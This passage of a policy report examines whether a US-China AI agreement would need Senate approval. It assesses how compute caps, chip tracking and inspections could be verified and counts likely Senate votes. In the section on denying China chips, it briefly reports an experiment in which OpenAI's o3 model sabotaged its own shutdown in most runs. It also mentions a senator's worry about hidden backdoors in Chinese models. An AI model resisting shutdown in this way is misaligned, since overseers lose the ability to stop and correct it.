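| Report serious AI accidents to the other country | No |
| Change the rules on exporting chips | Probably not |
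| Limit the computing power companies may use to train a civilian model | Arguable |
| Apply the same limit to the Pentagon and its contractors | Probably |
| Ban a class of autonomous weapons | Yes |

The third case is the hardest. The law applies only to an agreement that limits armed forces or armaments, and the limit must be militarily significant. A senator could argue that any limit on training meets the second condition because AI matters so much to military power, but that alone would not meet the first. A ceiling on steel production, for example, could weaken a country in war, but steel is not an armament. The better argument for applying the law is that the Pentagon buys AI from private companies, so a limit on the models those companies may train also limits what the military can buy.

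Negotiators could try to avoid the problem by exempting military systems. That would make the agreement easier to defend as a civilian measure, but each government would have to worry about what the other was training under the exemption. An agreement that covered military systems would be worth more but much harder to conclude without Congress.

Courts are unlikely to settle the question. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide a suit by Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress over Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan. Senators have had more success with political pressure. George W. Bush at first wanted an informal understanding with Russia. In March 2002 Joseph Biden and Jesse Helms, who had opposed each other over the INF Treaty and the test ban, jointly told the administration that they expected a treaty, and Bush agreed to what became the Moscow Treaty. Senators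 of both parties may well expect an AI agreement with China to be a treaty too, if only to protect their own role.

A limit on private companies would probably need legislation even if it were part of a treaty. A president has no general power to tell an American company how large a model it may train, and ratifying a treaty would not necessarily provide that power. After the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress took another 18 months to pass the law that let inspectors into private chemical plants. If the House has to vote on the domestic rules anyway, a president may prefer to put them in a single bill with the agreement.

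### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump met Xi Jinping three times in 2026 before December. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Stanford University's DigiChina project published *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum in which specialists considered the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for dialogue.

The leaders made more specific commitments in Washington in September. According to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two countries agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

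The American fact sheet described the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list still called it AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the fact sheet, the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

Neither document explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had at least described the kind of event that required a warning. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the Associated Press saw no major breakthrough at the summit, but that some experts it consulted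 thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters that they had agreed to develop joint guardrails, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

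Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding on military AI. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. In 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

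The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentioned neither guardrails nor a military understanding. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it describes what Xi wanted, not what the two men had agreed. More than a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

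All of these are best read as political commitments. Neither government has published a binding text, and none of their public statements provides for inspections, data exchanges or any other verification. The incident channel could become an executive agreement, as the hotline did, and it would still not need the Senate's approval because it would not limit weapons. A binding promise of human control might come under the 1961 law if it stopped the armed forces from using weapons they wanted, but would be less likely to if it only repeated what American commanders already had to do.

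Trump showed little interest in going further. In Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His administration had tightened its controls on AI chips three days earlier. He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a president gives up by avoiding the Senate

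In March 2015, during the Iran talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the deal in May 2018, less than three years after Obama concluded it, and did not need Congress's permission to do so. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

Treaties are less secure than the senators' letter implied. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump from the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. Congress required 120 days' warning before Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. In 2020 his administration gave notice without waiting, and its lawyers argued that the requirement was unconstitutional.

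Even so, a treaty probably has a better chance of lasting, partly because a president can rarely find 67 votes without some from the other party. Senators from that party who voted for the treaty then have a reason to defend it when their own party takes the White House. If a president avoids the Senate because the other party is hostile, that hostility remains when his successor takes office.

Suppose a new president takes office every four years. Each new president has a 50 per cent chance of dropping an executive agreement and a 10 per cent chance of dropping a treaty. Over 12 years, the executive agreement would last an average of:

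4 + (0.5 × 4) + (0.5² × 4) = 7 years

A treaty that the Senate approved would last an average of:

4 + (0.9 × 4) + (0.9² × 4) = 10.8 years

If the Senate had a 40 per cent chance of approving the treaty, the average would fall to 4.3 years, because there would usually be no treaty. On these figures, the president should try for a treaty only if its chance of approval is above about 65 per cent.

The calculation gives every year equal value. This suits an incident channel, since one that closes after seven years has still been useful for seven years, but it suits a limit on training less well. If one country holds back while the other secretly prepares to resume, the first could be worse off when the agreement ends than if it had never joined. Beijing would have to consider that risk before every American election, and would probably offer less for an agreement it expected to lose.

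## How well could an AI agreement be monitored by the standards applied to arms treaties?

If a president sent the Senate an AI agreement with China, the Intelligence Committee would probably assess, as it did for SALT II, how likely the United States was to catch a violation of each limit. American agencies could probably find a very large data centre and keep track of most new AI chips. With inspectors on site, they would have a fair chance of noticing forbidden work at a known data centre. They would probably miss a small research project or a change to the software in a weapon.

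*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement detailed enough to assess by arms treaty standards. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because they think it could cause human extinction. Neither government has proposed anything so ambitious.

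### What the draft would limit

Developers create an AI model by training it, which takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The draft caps that number at 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) for training a new model and 10²³ for modifying an old one. Any training above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are low, since between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025.

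The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building under monitoring. Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. The draft also restricts research that would make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

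On the draft's assumptions, one H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A cluster of 1,000 would therefore reach the cap in:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

The last column of this table gives the judgment of Scher and colleagues. The third applies their assumptions to a much larger run.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the cap (10²⁴) | Time for a run 100 times larger (10²⁶) | Could others find it? |
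|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | With difficulty |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | With great difficulty |

To enforce the cap itself, monitors would have to find clusters of about 100 chips. If only a training run 100 times larger than the cap allows would be dangerous, they could concentrate on clusters of about 10,000 chips, which are much easier to find. A senator applying the "adequate" standard of the 1970s would therefore need to know how much training makes a model dangerous. Nobody knows this, so the draft sets its cap low.

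### Finding the chips

Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment and power lines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a building below 10 megawatts can hold more computing power every year.

For smaller clusters, records of who bought the chips are more useful than photographs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular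 buildings, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies can presumably match more.

Chips that have already been sold are the hardest to account for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. The 900,000-chip difference is enough to fill 90 data centres with 10,000 chips each. Senators faced the same kind of problem in 1988, when they were uncertain how many SS-20 missiles the Soviet Union had.

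The draft goes further than the INF Treaty by allowing inspections of undeclared sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But its Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's first two members would be the United States and China, so China could veto any inspection of its own territory. The right to inspect would be even weaker than under the test ban, whose inspections John Warner dismissed in 1999. Senators would almost certainly demand a change.

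New chips would be easier to track. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small centres may be able to train one model together. Tracking chips depends on access to every important factory, including those in China's growing chip industry.

Monitors might also get information from any of the technicians, suppliers and researchers a large data centre needs. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, which would matter a great deal to someone reporting on the Chinese government.

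### Checking what known chips are doing

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot see what they are calculating. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for its users (called inference). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six "layers" of verification for agreements that cover thousands of chips running for months.

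| Layer | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What work each chip has done | Present versions are not secure enough against a state |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Needs development |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs development |
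| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites and false declarations | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in the official account | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Secret purchases, sites and plans | Already exists |

Baker and colleagues think that any one of these layers, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance, and that together they would cover one another's weaknesses. They acknowledge that a cheating state could probably evade the first three until engineers make much more progress. The other three are less independent than they look, because a small, loyal team could keep its secret from whistleblower programmes, interviewers and foreign spies.

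Work on the technical layers was still at an early stage in 2026. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements of the electric current drawn by one type of Nvidia chip, including cases in which training was hidden within workloads declared as inference.

The results cover a single kind of chip, so they provide little evidence about a whole data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a timestamped fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. If a monitor later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The design does not address undeclared chips.

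AI companies have shown some interest in such tools. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. Amodo makes verification hardware and would benefit from that support.

Estimates of how long the work would take are fairly similar. Scher and colleagues expect work on chip features that could resist a cautious state to take two to five years. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, says governments could verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort.

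Until then, inspectors would have to do most of the monitoring in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also restrict how much data passes between groups of chips. Training usually needs far more of this traffic than inference does, so a data centre with slow connections could serve its users but would struggle to train a large model. If inspectors still had doubts, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off. Inspectors can easily verify that a chip is idle, but shutting chips down would lose their owner a lot of money.

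The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. The American and Chinese militaries would both want this exception, and sceptical senators would expect China to cheat there first.

### A halt to development, and limits on research

A complete ban is easier to monitor than a limit, as the INF Treaty showed. A halt to frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models, would only partly share this advantage. Any training run above the cap would be illegal, but the chips would remain legal and in use for inference. To get the full benefit of a ban, governments would have to destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild its capacity, but they would rather keep the benefits of existing AI.

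Research is much harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, including automated reviews of computer code, resident auditors and sting operations. It also cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in the prominent models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

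Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips, which makes them easier for monitors to notice. Probably only tens of thousands of people can do this work, so governments could also interview many of them and follow their careers.

The second advantage is shrinking because AI systems, which are easier to copy and harder to find than scientists, now do a growing share of the research at leading companies. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do enough research for their everyday use to be a serious problem, but that judgment is now out of date. Monitors would also need to know what people were asking permitted models to do, and the draft leaves open how difficult that would be.

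### Grades for the draft

These grades are the author's analysis, not an intelligence estimate. They use the same scale as the SALT II grades and, like them, assume that current practices continue. They also assume that inspectors have full access to declared sites.

| Provision | Grade | How soon | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register clusters above 10,000 H100s | High | During construction | Visible buildings and power lines |
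| Register clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 | Moderate | Months | Satellites are less reliable, but purchases leave records |
| Register clusters of 16 to 1,000 | Low | Perhaps never | Ordinary buildings can hold them |
| Track new chips | High outside China, moderate inside | Weeks to months | Few factories, but China is building its own industry |
| Cap training at declared sites | Moderate | Days | Inspectors are present, but their tools are unproven |
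| Cap training at hidden sites | Low | Perhaps after the run | About 100 chips are enough |
| Cap changes to existing models | Low | Perhaps never | 16 unregistered chips could reach this cap in 73 days |
| Restrict research | Low | Perhaps years | Many experiments need few chips |

SALT II did better, with high or high-moderate grades for most of its numerical limits. A narrower AI agreement that covered only clusters above 10,000 H100s and training runs of about 10²⁶ operations could come closer, with mostly high or moderate grades.

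The 1963 test ban is a precedent for leaving out what monitors cannot see. War on the Rocks, an online security journal, points out that the ban excluded underground tests, the category that would have required intrusive verification. The journal calls the monitoring of computing resources "moderately transparent". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by specialists on both sides, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. But an agreement limited to what monitors can see would still permit small experiments, which could eventually make its limits on large data centres much less useful.

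### Rules on military use

The draft has no separate rules for weapons. A rule that humans must be involved in military decisions, like the understanding Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, would get a low grade. Satellites can count drones on an airfield, but they cannot show whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire. An inspector could watch a demonstration, but a software update could change the drone's behaviour the next day.

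*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares monitoring an AI agreement with monitoring the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by measuring neutrons. Experts on both sides could check such a reading, but no comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do.

In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. They say civilian and military AI are so alike, and so widely used, that inspectors could not check one without learning secrets about the other. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn little about a country's conventional forces.

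This argument is strong for weapons software but weaker for data centres. Baker and colleagues want devices that would check whether an operator had followed the rules without revealing its code or data. If engineers can build them, inspections would reveal much less than Vaynman and Volpe fear. Neither government could rely on such devices at present.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies should agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This might help monitors tell military systems from civilian ones, but it would not show whether a human was making the decisions.

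### How AI differs from missiles

| | Missiles | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What monitors can see | Silos, submarines and test flights | Large data centres, but not software or small clusters |
| Example of a hidden force | 100 missiles, about 4 per cent of the SALT II limit | 10,000 H100s, about 0.05 per cent of the world's leading AI chips |
| Warning time | Several years of test flights | Months of construction, then days or months of training |
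| Response | Load spare warheads or build more missiles | Resume training on existing chips |

The example in the second row matters because a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a run 100 times over the cap in four months. Monitors who had accounted for 99.9 per cent of the world's chips could still miss the cluster.

China could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and starting training in its declared data centres the same day. The United States would know at once, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the cap in three hours and finish the larger run in 12 days.

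The United States could respond quickly too, because the draft would leave its chips in place. If both countries could restart equally fast, neither would gain much from an open breakout. Robert Gates defended New START with a similar argument. For AI, the argument fails if the danger is a model that its makers cannot control, because a second country racing to train another such model would add to the risk. It also assumes that the president could get private companies to restart promptly.

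Fujimoto and Benz note that AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did, which makes slow negotiations a problem. The SALT II talks took more than six years. An AI agreement that took as long to negotiate could limit chips and methods that were already obsolete.

### Better algorithms and stolen models

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. A violator would at first need about 117 H100s to reach the draft's cap in 100 days. If the trend continued, the number needed to train an equally capable model in the same time would fall quickly:

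| Years after the agreement | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 117 |
| 1 | 39 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 |

After two years, a violator could use a cluster too small to appear on the register. Governments could lower the 16-chip threshold, but they would soon be trying to monitor ordinary computers. Algorithmic progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as violations require fewer chips.

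Supporters of the draft reply that this is why it restricts research. Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, since most companies and scientists obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's gains would take ten years at a tenth of the effort. But this reply depends on the research restrictions, which are the part of the agreement that would be hardest to monitor. A government running a secret programme would not be deterred by its own law, and AI systems could replace some of the scientists who gave up the work.

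The draft also lets its technical body immediately lower the thresholds for 30 days if there is a security risk. After that, both the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change. This is sensible for such a fast-moving technology, but senators would be voting on limits that officials could later alter. They might well demand a vote on such changes, as the Intelligence Committee did for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

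Neither satellites nor a register of chips would reveal the theft of a trained model. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a model with a trillion weights would fit on a portable drive. A country that stole the file would have the model without training it. It would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

Scher and Thiergart want work on protecting model weights to begin early, and suggest keeping them inside closely monitored data centres. A halt would also limit what a thief could gain, because nobody would be producing more capable models to steal. This is a good reply for a complete halt, but a weaker one for an agreement that lets companies keep training under supervision, since each new model would be worth stealing. A halt also wouldn't recover the many models whose developers have already published the weights. The draft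 relies on its cap on modifications to stop people from making those models much more capable, and that cap is one of the hardest to enforce.

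## Would Senate hawks accept partial verification of an AI agreement?

Senate hawks would probably accept a partly verifiable AI agreement with China if it committed the United States only to steps it wanted to take anyway. Most of them would probably refuse a limit on training AI models, because they think the United States is ahead in a race and that China would cheat. Both are inferences from what senators said in 2026 and how the Senate treated earlier treaties, since no president has put such a limit to a vote. But a president would not need most of the hawks' votes, because in the Senate that meets in January 2027, a treaty could pass with 11 Republican votes if every Democrat supported it.

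### What senators have said

Far more senators have supported talks than binding limits. On 23 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping's summit with Trump in Washington, 17 Democrats led by Chris Van Hollen sent Trump a letter asking him to seek a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. The letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, called for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". They have not promised to vote for a pause, but they are the largest group of senators to have raised one with the president.

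Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, took the opposite view in a letter of 13 May to senior officials, printed in *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He called the idea of an AI "grand bargain" naive, arguing that China had a long history of breaking its commitments and that AI would be harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. But he was open to narrower talks, and wrote that it was worth asking China to match any policy the United States should adopt for its own security "even if we knew the PRC may cheat".

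Semafor collected three other senators' views after Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

| Senator | Date in 2026 | Talks with China about AI | Binding limits shared with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders (independent) | 11 May | For | For a treaty banning superintelligence |
| Jim Banks (Republican) | 13 May | For, on a few subjects | Against an arms control agreement |
| James Lankford (Republican) | May | For | Wants "some kind of international agreement", terms unstated |
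| Andy Kim (Democrat) | May | Open to them | No stated position |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | May | "Very wary" | No stated position |
| Van Hollen and 16 other Democrats | 23 September | For | For a formal agreement, and for considering a pause |

Senators who fear AI may still not want a deal with China about it. Blumenthal doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and expected talks to lead to the theft of American technology. Yet Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, demanded a vote on their bill for federal testing of AI systems, citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites.

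Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has written that "auditing produces limited assurances". Semafor reported that he was warning that Chinese AI models used by American companies might contain hidden backdoors. He was not discussing how to monitor an agreement. The remark suggests he would also distrust technical checks on Chinese data centres, but that is a guess.

Other senators have called for limits in American law. John Thune, the Republican leader, said on 14 September that guardrails on the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, went much further on 7 December, calling for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and on chip sales to China (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Support for domestic rules may not produce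 votes for a treaty, or even for a domestic bill. By late September, talks between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on an AI safety bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Counting to 67

Before the November election, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic caucus held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska brought the Democratic caucus to 56, leaving 44 Republicans (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 100 senators vote and the whole Democratic caucus votes yes, a treaty needs 11 Republican votes. It would need 20 if the vote took place before the new Senate meets in January.

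Past treaties give some idea of whether a quarter of Republicans is a lot to ask.

| Treaty | President's party | Republicans in favour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF, 1988 | Republican | 42 of 46 | 91 per cent |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Democratic | 29 of 55 | 53 per cent |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Democratic | 4 of 54 | 7 per cent |
| New START, 2010 | Democratic | 13 of 42 | 31 per cent |
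| AI treaty, 2027 (needed) | Republican | 11 of 44 | 25 per cent |

Three of the four treaties won more than the two-thirds vote an AI treaty would need. But the Democrats may not be united. If ten of them shared Blumenthal's doubts and voted no, the treaty would need 21 Republicans, or nearly half of the Republicans in the Senate. If every Democrat supported legislation instead, it would need only four Republicans to end debate in the Senate, though the House would also have to pass it.

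The new majority will also give Democrats the committee chairmanships, so no Republican chairman could refuse to hold hearings on the treaty, as Jesse Helms did for two years with the test ban.

### The argument for denying China chips instead

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, make one of the fullest cases for refusing an AI agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that China would cheat, that governments cannot count and cap AI as they did missiles, and that the United States should deny China the means to build AI.

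The hawks argue that American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that China would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes a U.S.-China agreement covering only disasters that would hurt both governments, such as losing control of AI that can copy itself. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a growing share of AI research or a sudden rise in chip use, and each would slow or pause specified work if the signs appeared. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying makes sense.

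Her plan would work better than a general promise of restraint, because a government has less reason to break a rule that protects it from its own mistakes. But China would have to fear losing control of AI more than it fears falling behind. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, doubts that it does. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that the Americans sent technical experts to the two governments' 2024 AI talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. Some of Wagman's warning signs would also be hard to see from outside a company. Dodge and Hochberg therefore have the better argument about detection for now, though they have not shown that China would cheat on every rule.

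Their second argument is that AI has no fixed military form. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this section of their paper.) The argument is good against trying to verify how people use AI, but much weaker against a limit on large data centres or new chips, which monitors can count.

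Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy also depends on knowing where the chips are. A bill from Cotton would require location tracking on advanced chips and make exporters report any that buyers diverted, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). If Congress passed it to enforce export controls, the tracking could also help verify an agreement. It would not find chips already smuggled into China or chips that China made itself.

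The United States has a large advantage to protect by denying China advanced chips. In his June testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, former State Department official David Feith (2026) gave senators an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. But he also cited an estimate that smugglers had evaded export controls to bring China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, was about a third of China's computing power. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing them.

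Supporters of an agreement can fairly ask why hawks tolerate leaks in export controls but not in a treaty. Hawks can answer, with good reason, that leaky export controls mean the United States has given up some sales, while a leaky treaty means American companies have stopped their own work as a Chinese competitor continues.

However, denying China chips would do nothing about an American company losing control of its own model. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow it, and in seven when they had. Yet Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should go "as quickly as possible". This is the largest gap in their argument, because a senator who takes the experiment seriously has a reason to want limits on American companies as well as Chinese ones.

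They also argue from history that democracies do not enforce arms treaties. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. The slow American responses to later Soviet and Russian violations support this argument. But these were mostly failures to act on good information, so they do not show that monitoring is useless. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspections and data exchanges despite their rivalry.

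### Why some hawks might vote yes

A Republican president's sponsorship would probably help most. It helped the Moscow Treaty pass unanimously, even though the treaty had no verification rules of its own. Republican senators showed signs of the same loyalty in 2026. Lankford backed the administration's plan for talks, and the Republican whip, John Barrasso, rejected suggestions that Trump might concede too much to Xi, IANS reported.

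Trump would have to want an agreement, though. On 14 September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Thune thought Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails, but he was talking about American rules (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). If Trump offered China better chips in return for promises about safety, he could lose votes in both parties. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, already accuses him of giving China the technology it needs to win.

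Banks's test gives hawks another reason to vote yes. It resembles the best defence of the Moscow Treaty, which was that the United States planned to make the cuts anyway. Under this test, Banks could support a promise to report AI accidents, protect models from theft or keep them away from terrorists, but not a limit on training, because he wants the United States to be the first to build AI that improves itself.

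The same test has a different result for senators who want the United States to stop whatever China does. In September, Sanders proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A senator who would vote for that ban loses little by asking China to match it, even if verification is poor.

Fear of losing control of AI could persuade some hawks too. Banks wrote that companies might not be able to control powerful AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American researchers went to China before the May summit to argue that both countries faced this danger. If Chinese leaders came to believe this, they would be less likely to cheat. But someone who fears a single runaway model should also be more afraid of a hidden project.

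Both effects appear when a senator weighs the benefit of Chinese compliance against the loss from undetected cheating, as with earlier treaties. The treaty is worth having if the chance of timely detection exceeds the figure in the last column. The values are invented, and benefits and losses are in arbitrary units.

| What the senator believes | Chance of cheating | Benefit | Loss | Detection needed |
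|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is mainly a race | 60 per cent | 10 | 100 | Over 93 per cent |
| Both countries fear losing control | 30 per cent | 50 | 200 | Over 42 per cent |
| They do, and one hidden model could be disastrous | 30 per cent | 50 | 1,000 | Over 88 per cent |

Shared fear makes partial verification more acceptable in the second case. It has much less effect in the third, because the senator thinks a single failure would be so damaging. Supporters would therefore need to persuade hawks that China shares the fear and that a project small enough to hide could not cause the disaster.

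### Why most would probably vote no

The Senate's 1999 debate over the nuclear test ban treaty is the closest precedent for a limit on AI training. Hawks would raise the same two objections to an AI limit, that small violations would escape detection and that American laboratories would have to give up too much. This time they would also be defending an American lead in AI, which Senator Banks wants to "maintain and extend."

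Stronger inspections might not win these senators over. Blumenthal's worry about theft resembles the fear for trade secrets in the Chemical Weapons Convention debate, and having Chinese inspectors in American data centres would increase that worry.

A crisis could also end the Senate's interest in an agreement, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended its interest in SALT II. A Chinese attack on Taiwan would probably have the same effect, even if it made AI no harder to monitor.

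### How much warning the American lead provides

In May, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported a Commerce Department finding that a leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the best American ones. McGuire thinks tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. China would then have more reason to accept limits on both countries, and to keep to them, because it would fear American retaliation.

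A longer lead would also give monitors more time. Suppose both countries freeze their AI development and China secretly continues at its usual pace. American companies need two months to restart, so an eight-month lead gives monitors six months to find the project. The table assumes an independent 10 per cent chance of detection each month.

| American lead | Time to find the project | Chance of finding it in time |
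|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 47 per cent |
| 18 months | 16 months | 81 per cent |
| 24 months | 22 months | 90 per cent |

A hidden project would probably have fewer chips than China's main companies and progress more slowly, which would give monitors more time to detect it. But if China stole the latest American model, monitors might have almost no warning.

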